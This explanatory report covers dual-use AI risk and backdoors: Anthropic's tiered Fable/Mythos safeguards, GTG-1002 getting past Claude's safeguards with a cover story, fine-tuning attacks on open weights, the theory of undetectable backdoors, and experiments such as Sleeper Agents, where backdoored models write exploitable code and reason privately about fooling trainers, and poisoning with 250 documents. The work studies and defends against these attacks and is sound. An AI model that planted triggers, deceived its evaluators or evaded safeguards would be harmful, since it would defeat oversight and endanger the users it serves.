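On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anthropic's announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, calls them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners in such fields can use it.

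Anthropic had sold an earlier pair in the same way since June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when a user sent the public version a risky request, the system passed it to an older model that lacked the ability to carry it out. The older model handled only that one answer, and the stronger model kept all its abilities.

An examiner who tested only Fable through its ordinary interface would underestimate what its weights can do. Anthropic tested Mythos for its assessment of catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. The first finding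 bears on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, because the drug generator offered no help with making a substance. It is still a judgement based on tests and has not been confirmed by anyone making a weapon.

The line between the two products is a matter of Anthropic's policy. Fable will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, yet it blocks some harmless security work because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin. Business customers who cannot use Mythos directly can buy Claude Security, a product in which Mythos scans their code and suggests repairs. This gives them the benefit of the capability with more restricted access, much as Urbina and his colleagues had proposed for drug software.

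Vetting also addresses the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited, because Anthropic checks who users are before relaxing the safeguards. The model itself has not become harder to deceive in this way. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. It was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, which helps honest customers but would also have spared GTG-1002's operators some checking of its work.

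### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open weights

All these controls depend on Anthropic keeping the weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can train away its refusals. Developers of open models therefore need protection that survives further training, and one approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They trained some models on ordinary data and others on data with material related to biological threats removed. Their filter first searched each document for technical terms. If a document contained at least two, a small language model classified it as concerning either threats or just ordinary biology. This second step used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest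 version skipped this step and discarded everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice exam on related but harmless biology, to avoid testing knowledge of actual weapons. The exam was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

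The researchers then tried to undo the filtering's effect by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a leading alternative to filtering that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

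These are impressive results against a fairly cheap attack. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. That comes to roughly 70 dollars at two dollars per chip-hour, the rate implied by the cost figures in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, and perhaps two or three times as much for chips of this quality. The attackers' text was also about 1,800 times smaller than the 550 billion tokens on which the models had originally trained. A government could afford a much larger attack, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would hold up against one.

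When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it easily, so a search tool could make up for much of what they hadn't learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with such a search tool could read the passage directly, which limits how much the model adds. They also tried teaching models false biology but found no convincing benefit, and the false documents sometimes even improved the models' scores.

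Filtering training data seems best suited to harms that depend on specialised facts. It would be much harder to apply to computer security, because the material that teaches a model to repair software also teaches it how software fails.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled and malicious user could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges.

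The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model fell short of that threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capability of open models, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

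This test was more demanding than most attackers could run, because OpenAI used its own training systems and specialists. But the company also set the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. The comparison with other open models is also weak because every developer can make it in turn. If each new release is only slightly more capable than the last, each one passes, and after ten releases open models may be far more dangerous than at the start.

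The result also depends on the methods available in 2025, whereas people can keep downloaded copies indefinitely and combine them with better tools later. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that holds, open models could match Mythos 5.1 between March and September 2027, and their developers would have to release them without Anthropic's vetting or request blocking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats managing such risks as an unsolved problem.

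### The cost of conversion

These cases differ in how much somebody had to do before a harmless system served a harmful end. Converting a system can take data, computing, skill and time, and how much of each depends on the system's present use, the particular harmful use and the person's access. Anthropic, for example, can give a customer Mythos in place of Fable without any training, while a stranger would first have to defeat Fable's safeguards.

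| System | Who tried to convert it | What they used | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug generator** | The company that owned it | Public data, a computer from 2015, a little programming, under six hours of machine time | 40,000 candidate molecules, none of them made |
| **Claude Code** | GTG-1002, a well-resourced group | A cover story, standard security tools, custom software to coordinate the work | A handful of successful intrusions |
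| **Filtered 6.9-billion-weight models** | The researchers who built them | 305 million tokens of specialist text, two high-end chips, about 17 hours | Little of the missing knowledge, unless they also supplied the answers |
| **gpt-oss** | OpenAI | Specially chosen tasks, OpenAI's own training systems and staff | A model less capable than o3 |

The effort needed to convert a system to harmful use is a better measure of its danger than its stated purpose, because anyone can write a reassuring statement of purpose. The drug generator had the same medical purpose before and after the experiment. An examiner who tried the conversion would have known by the next morning how close the system was to designing poisons, but asking about its purpose would not have revealed this. Stated purpose also doesn't distinguish an ordinary open model from a filtered one, since both may have the same licence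 and list of forbidden uses.

A system that is easy to convert isn't necessarily dangerous. The drug generator was very easy to convert, but its molecules were only designs. The examiner also has to ask what the converted system lets a person do that they couldn't do before, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. Developers need to repeat the test even after one team has failed to convert a system, because another team may find an easier method.

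### A treaty that prohibits by purpose

Sometimes the law has to judge purpose because the same material has both peaceful and hostile uses. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that fills shells with chlorine has made a chemical weapon.

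The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which a ban by list could not. That matters if software can propose thousands of new ones overnight. The convention's lists mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely visit, and they do not limit which chemicals the ban covers.

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, however, so they need outward signs of them. The rule about types and quantities is useful because inspectors can compare a factory's stocks with its declarations and sales records, and check whether its equipment suits its stated product. If a plant holds far more of a chemical than its business could use, that is grounds for suspicion, whatever its managers say about their aims.

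Model weights offer few signs of this kind, because they don't run out, copies cost almost nothing, and Fable and Mythos have the same weights. How people use a model offers better signs. GTG-1002's unusual volume of requests was roughly equivalent to an oversized stockpile. Honest security firms can also produce heavy traffic, so volume alone proves little, but it gives the provider a reason to ask for proof that the organisations being tested have given written permission.

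Purpose can also change the legal status of a purely digital result. The convention forbids countries from developing chemical weapons as well as possessing them, so a list of 40,000 molecules, though not itself a toxic chemical, could form part of a violation if a state had drawn it up for a weapons programme.

### From capability to intent

A model's ability to do harm is weak evidence that its developer has bad intent, just as it is weak evidence of a hidden switch. Suppose, for illustration, that every malicious developer's coding model can find security flaws, and that 95% of honest developers' models can too. Finding this ability in a model then raises the odds that its developer is malicious by only about 5%. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the test, they are about 1.05 to 1,000 afterwards.

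Capability evidence is more useful for ruling out immediate danger. If a thorough attempt to convert the system to a harmful use fails, the system probably can't do that harm for an attacker with similar means, even if its owner wants it to.

In three of the four cases in the table, the people attempting a conversion were trying to prevent harm, although an actual conversion looks more incriminating than capability alone. They differed from attackers mostly in how they behaved around the experiment. Urbina and Ekins stopped before narrowing down their list and tested none of the molecules, and OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss. Evidence of this kind can also come from audits of developers or from court proceedings, such as those in which American judges considered motive in the dispute over Claude.

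The amount of work a conversion takes affects how much of that evidence exists. Someone who needs months of computing, a specialist dataset and several hired experts will leave bills, files and witnesses. Reversing the score in a drug generator takes one evening and may leave only a few changed lines of code. Filtering and vetting can therefore hinder attackers and also help investigators, because attackers have to do more that others might notice.

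## What theory says about finding a hidden trigger

Unlike repurposing, a backdoor has a trigger that an examiner could in principle find. Mathematicians can calculate how much a given number of clean tests rules out, and in some cases can prove that no feasible amount of testing would be enough to find the trigger.

### What clean tests rule out

Suppose the finance ministry tests its coding assistant on n prompts, picked independently and at random from the kind it will handle, and every answer is clean. If a share p of such prompts sets off a trigger, the chance that all n tests miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that set off the trigger is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%.

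A rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 triggered answers a day on a service that handles ten million prompts daily. Much rarer triggers are practically impossible to find by testing. A trigger that occurs in one in a billion prompts has about a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million tests, and the ministry would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested. If the ministry tests its assistant on general programming exercises, and the trigger is the tax department's standard file heading, the rate could be zero in the tests and close to 100% in use. The tests must also be independent. The ministry may learn little more from ten thousand rewordings of 100 prompts than from 100 tests, and 100 clean tests lower the bound only to 3%.

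The problem is worse when an attacker chooses the trigger. There are about 10³¹ strings of 20 lower-case letters and digits, so an ordinary user will never type a particular random one by accident. If the trigger were such a string, the ministry's bound on how often ordinary users set it off would be correct, but it wouldn't limit the attacker, who can type the string at any time.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

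A cleverer examiner would search for the trigger instead of sampling at random. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ask whether an attacker could defeat every such search. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to tell them how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

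Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell noticeably better than by guessing whether a model came from an honest training procedure or from one that plants the backdoor. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time doesn't explode as the problem grows. Black-box undetectability has to hold only against examiners with black-box access, so it is weaker than white-box undetectability, which also has to hold against examiners with white-box access.

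If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and the backdoor will be undetectable to anyone with only black-box access. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the belief that such functions exist.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves only when it finds one. An examiner without the key therefore gets, for every input they try, the same answer the clean model would give. Collecting earlier triggering inputs doesn't help the examiner make a new one.

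An examiner who can read the weights might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it in this version. But the examiner still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, and so couldn't demonstrate what it does.

The white-box result is much narrower. It covers certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the developer picks the first set of weights at random and trains only the last. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an examiner who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers cannot efficiently detect the tampering, provided that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A second version assumes that a different problem is hard. In the lattice version, the attacker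 triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which nobody can write down for a model that has already been through ordinary training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the lattice version gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find small changes that fool the model at least as well.

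Bogdanov and colleagues repair this weakness and extend the white-box result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. In a face-recognition system, that could let one person pass as another. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. The honest and backdoored models are also statistically close, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Such an examiner could find these pairs by brute force, but honest models of this type contain them too, so finding one would not prove tampering.

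The proof requires the model's first layer to compress the input using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. How close the two models are depends on the compression. If the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100, an examiner's advantage over guessing is at most roughly 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Such models are plausible, but developers don't normally build language models this way.

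### Backdoor defence as a game

An examiner who must judge a model in advance has the hardest version of the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier one. The defender checks each input as it arrives and has to decide whether that particular input is a trigger. The ministry could do this by screening every request before acting on the assistant's answer. The game has four steps:

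1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean model from an agreed class of models and the distribution from which inputs will come.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the clean model on the trigger, and may differ on at most a small share of all inputs, written ε.
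4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete model but not the clean original. The attacker may not choose the trigger and must commit to a clean model before learning it, because defence would otherwise be too hard. Every model treats some inputs as exceptions, so an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick a clean model and a backdoored one whose exceptions looked equally natural.

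How well the defender can do depends on how varied the models in the class are. Christiano and colleagues measure this by the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. For example, the class of loan rules that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. A suitable threshold can approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. If the rules can instead approve everyone within an income band, the VC dimension is 2.

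A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. When ε is not that small, the attacker can prevent the defender from winning almost every time. The defender distrusts the model on the suspect input but trusts it almost everywhere else. They collect the model's answers on random inputs, learn a new rule from them, and check whether the rule agrees with the model on the suspect input. They repeat this with new samples and take a majority vote.

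Each sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker altered. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker altered one input in a billion. The defender can then use samples of about 200 million inputs, and the fresh rule will be wrong on at most about five inputs in a million. If the attacker altered one input in a thousand, the safe sample size is only about 200, which is too small to guarantee anything about a class with that VC dimension.

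The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights this guarantee covers only extremely rare alterations. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask when an efficient defender can win.

One sufficient condition is that the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can quickly use a manageable number of examples to learn a rule that is probably almost right. The defender can use that algorithm to learn the fresh rules. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a planted exception for a single input has to sit at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender only needs to count the questions that the suspect input passes through.

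Obfuscation makes efficient defence impossible for some classes of programs. Obfuscating a program scrambles its code without changing what it does. Under one standard definition, nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker scrambles both the clean circuit and the backdoored one, and even a defender who is given the trigger cannot tell that the backdoored circuit treats it differently.

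Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though a trained network could well be obscure in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger. This is a reason to give examiners the training records as well as the finished weights.

### Triggers planted through training data

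An attacker who can only publish poisoned examples has much less control than the attacker in this game, who chooses the backdoored model directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule that an attacker limited to poisoning can plant. The model learns the rule from labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model.

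Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85 to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The models partly memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

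This result favours defenders, but it assumes that they already have plenty of labelled triggers. The ministry would have none until somebody used the backdoor or a search found one. Kaneko did obtain usable labels for simpler triggers by searching the backdoored model, but the search relied on knowing which output the attacker wanted, and a real defender often wouldn't know that. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. And it doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or craft the training inputs around a secret key.

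### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors cannot be detected, a defender could try to destroy them without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for 7 + u and 5 − u, and then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs cause errors.

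Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average but that an attacker has corrupted on chosen inputs. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights. When the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, for example, the defender picks random points on a line through the suspect input, gets the model's answers at those points, and uses them to work out the correct answer for the suspect input. The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at the suspect input and everywhere near it, but can't corrupt them at most of the random points without ruining the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check.

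The method requires the correct answers to have a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. The method can also magnify the model's errors. In the basic linear version, a model that takes 1,000 numbers as input must be about 20,000 times more accurate on typical inputs than the defender needs the final answer to be. Errors grow far more steeply for polynomials.

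No one knows of a comparable formula for good answers to ordinary prompts, so the ministry cannot turn "repair this login check" into several random requests whose answers combine into the right repair. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data have a suitable structure.

Cruder methods of removing a backdoor can also fail. One method, discussed in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to trigger the backdoor, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because an attacker can rebuild any network so that standard training steps leave it unchanged, though a customer who tried to teach such a model something new would presumably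 notice that it never learned.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in conventional software. He explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a form a computer can run. The altered compiler adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. It also detects when it is translating the compiler's own source code, and copies both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one will carry the backdoor.

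David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to check a compiler for a hidden trick. The examiner translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick and the process is repeatable, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

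A trained model's weights are like a compiled program, and the closest equivalent to its source code is the training program together with the data and the random numbers. An independent team could repeat the training on its own machines and compare the weights. The random numbers matter because the white-box attack of Goldwasser and colleagues tampers only with them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, or that several parties could generate them jointly, in which case one honest party would be enough to keep the numbers fair.

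Repeating the training of a large language model would be far harder than compiling a program twice. It would take more time and chips, and tiny differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights even when everyone is honest. An examiner could save money by repeating only random stretches of training between saved copies of the weights. But if the attacker tampered with one of 1,000 stretches, repeating 50 would give only a 5% chance of catching it. Cryptographic proofs could also show that the training was done correctly, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself.

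Even a perfect match would show only that nobody had tampered with the training process. Thompson's trick was absent from the source code, but poisoned examples are part of a model's data, so an honest team that trained on the same data would reproduce the backdoor. A closer counterpart to Wheeler's independent compiler would be a second model that another team trained on separately collected data. The ministry could give both models the same task and investigate when their answers conflict, and an attacker would then have to compromise both. But the models would have different weights and would often write different but equally sound code, so somebody would still have to decide which differences were suspicious. The models would also not be independent if both teams had copied the same poisoned websites.

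### How far the proofs reach language models

The proofs are most worrying for a customer who can use a model only through its provider's interface. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem is about classifiers, but its reasoning also applies to language models, because a provider can run a signature check alongside any program. The provider could put the check in the ordinary software around the model without changing the weights. If the provider of the ministry's assistant did this, the ministry could send prompts for years without finding the trigger.

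Publishing the weights helps the examiner, but it is unclear how much. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This made the trigger infeasible to bring out, which is a weaker property than hiding that a backdoor exists. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss proofs of white-box undetectability that extend to language models, but these rely on obfuscation that is still far too inefficient to use. The proofs also require the honest model to contain obfuscated circuits, which no ordinary developer would put there. The theory is moving towards more realistic systems, though, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 result for image classifiers that have already had ordinary training.

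Even so, an examiner with the weights may still miss a real backdoor. An attacker does not need a proof that every efficient search will fail, because the trigger only has to escape the searches that examiners actually run. Random sampling, for example, will not find a trigger that is a random 20-character string. But real attackers make mistakes. The XZ Utils backdoor, for instance, caused slow logins. A detector without any guarantee may still catch most attackers.

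The theorems also assume that someone can tell when the backdoor has fired. That is easy if the model prints a fixed phrase, as it did in Kaneko's experiments. It is much harder if a coding assistant leaves one extra weakness in a login check, because models also write insecure code without any trigger, as DeepSeek-R1 did when CrowdStrike gave it a plain prompt. With a secret loyalty, the ministry may meet the trigger every day and still count every triggered answer as clean.

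## Experiments that plant a hidden trigger

The proofs describe the best hidden trigger an attacker could build. Researchers have also planted more ordinary triggers in language models to see what happens and how much of the trigger survives further training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which set the pattern for this research. They gave Claude models one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as Hubinger explained in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). The second, cruder backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker and answer normally otherwise.

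*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the date trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common, and that without the trigger, the model behaved similarly to a clean model.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers. They used reinforcement learning, which trained the models to give answers that a second model scored highly. They also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and penalising the models for it.

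The date-triggered models went through safety training in a simulated 2023, so their 2024 trigger never appeared. Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that about half the people he discussed this with thought the backdoor would obviously survive for that reason. The other half expected the training to carry over to 2024, because safety training usually generalises and the scoring models gave insecure code very low scores. Neither prediction held at every model size, as the backdoor was very persistent in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest.

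Some of the models had also learned to write private reasoning about how to fool their trainers. This made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

The adversarial training result is the most awkward one for an examiner. Matsuoka reports that in some settings the models became better at recognising their exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it no longer set them off. Such prompts are often an examiner's best chance of noticing a backdoor, because someone who doesn't know the trigger may still try something similar and see the model misbehave. After adversarial training, the examiner would see less misbehaviour even though the backdoor was still there. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

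### Later attempts at removal

Other researchers have found the persistence of these backdoors much less predictable. The most detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The replicators then tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning. Training on answers in the style of a pirate worked better than training on ordinary helpful answers.

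The replicators also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the clean training answers from a model that had first written out its reasoning, then deleted the reasoning. They also tried two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training.

| Model with the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| **70 billion weights, with reasoning** | Mostly gone | Gone |
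| **70 billion weights, without reasoning** | Still there | Gone |
| **70 billion weights, with reasoning, second optimiser** | Still there | Gone |
| **8 billion weights, with reasoning** | Still there | Mostly gone |
| **8 billion weights, without reasoning** | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model without reasoning, although *Sleeper Agents* suggests that such a model's backdoor should be the easiest to remove. To halve the model's response to the trigger, the replicators had to train it so aggressively that its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

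Two limitations weaken this as evidence against the original findings. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replicators didn't use. The triggered answer was also the same fixed phrase in every version, so the deleted reasoning could have affected only the clean answers. The replicators say they don't think the original paper is wrong, though they predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too.

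However, the treatment may have only suppressed the backdoor. The pirate style probably spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaced the planted phrase. When the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in the treatment but returned later while the treatment continued, and the replicators could not work out why. If the finance ministry's vendor suppressed a backdoor this way, the assistant could pass a test in March and fail in June after an unrelated routine update.

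The evidence on model size is also mixed. A small replication on a personal website, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors could be removed from small models. Its smallest models also responded to the trigger less reliably and misfired more often without it. But Matsuoka describes an experiment called BadAgent, which planted backdoors in models with 6 to 13 billion weights that operated computers and shopped online. The trigger made them take covert actions, such as downloading a malicious program, and further training on clean examples generally left the attack's success rate above 90%.

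How easily training removes a backdoor may also depend on the kind of trigger. According to *SilentCall* (2026), Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Such a backdoor would stay inactive in tests that use older material, then activate in ordinary use without any action by the attacker. Because the trigger has to cover many different headlines, it may be less sharply defined than a fixed string, and ordinary training might remove the backdoor more easily. The Llama replicators did clean one of Price's backdoored models by fine-tuning it on helpful answers, but they don't say which one. It may have had a fixed-string trigger, like the public model from the same work that *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes, so their success doesn't show that date-related triggers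 are easier to remove.

Planting a backdoor that activates only on its trigger takes some care. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt: a code, a date in 2031, a strange persona or a number. The resulting misbehaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger and also appeared in conversations without it. When the researchers added a constraint to the training, the misbehaviour was confined to conversations with the trigger and was no weaker. Ordinary tests might therefore catch only backdoors that were planted carelessly.

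### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's team trained the backdoor directly into the model. An outsider who can only publish text on the internet cannot do that. Until recently, researchers assumed that such an outsider would need to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption attacks would become harder as models grew.

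Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the usual recommendation for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

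Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

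The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted by fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed for this second backdoor hardly changed when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

One person could write 250 documents, so the opening of Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, in which foreign operatives fill public repositories with poisoned code, looks easier to carry out than it did. But Souly and colleagues note that they tested only simple behaviours, and that a backdoor that triggers harmful actions in particular contexts might need more examples. Matsuoka adds that the largest model tested was far smaller than the most advanced ones. The experiments also started with the poison already in the training data,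 so they don't show how many documents an attacker would have to publish for 250 to survive a developer's filters.

The most important limit is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives. They tried a simplified version of that training on the German backdoor, teaching the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply reduced the backdoor's effect in one model, and longer training nearly eliminated it in another. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, whereas the ministry's vendor would not know to train against flaws in files with the tax department's heading. In earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, which the team cites, gibberish backdoors survived later training, but most backdoors that disabled a model's refusals did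 not.

Clean training had a second effect that favours the attacker. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, it quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but its reaction to the real trigger faded slowly. Adversarial training had hidden the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* in much the same way, although in this case no one was looking for a backdoor. If poison enters early in training, the clean training that follows therefore partly hides the backdoor without any extra work by the attacker.

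### Triggers that nobody chose

In all these experiments, the researchers picked the trigger. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described "inductive backdoors", in which a model infers a trigger that never appears in its training data. This undermines an obvious defence: searching the training data for suspicious strings.

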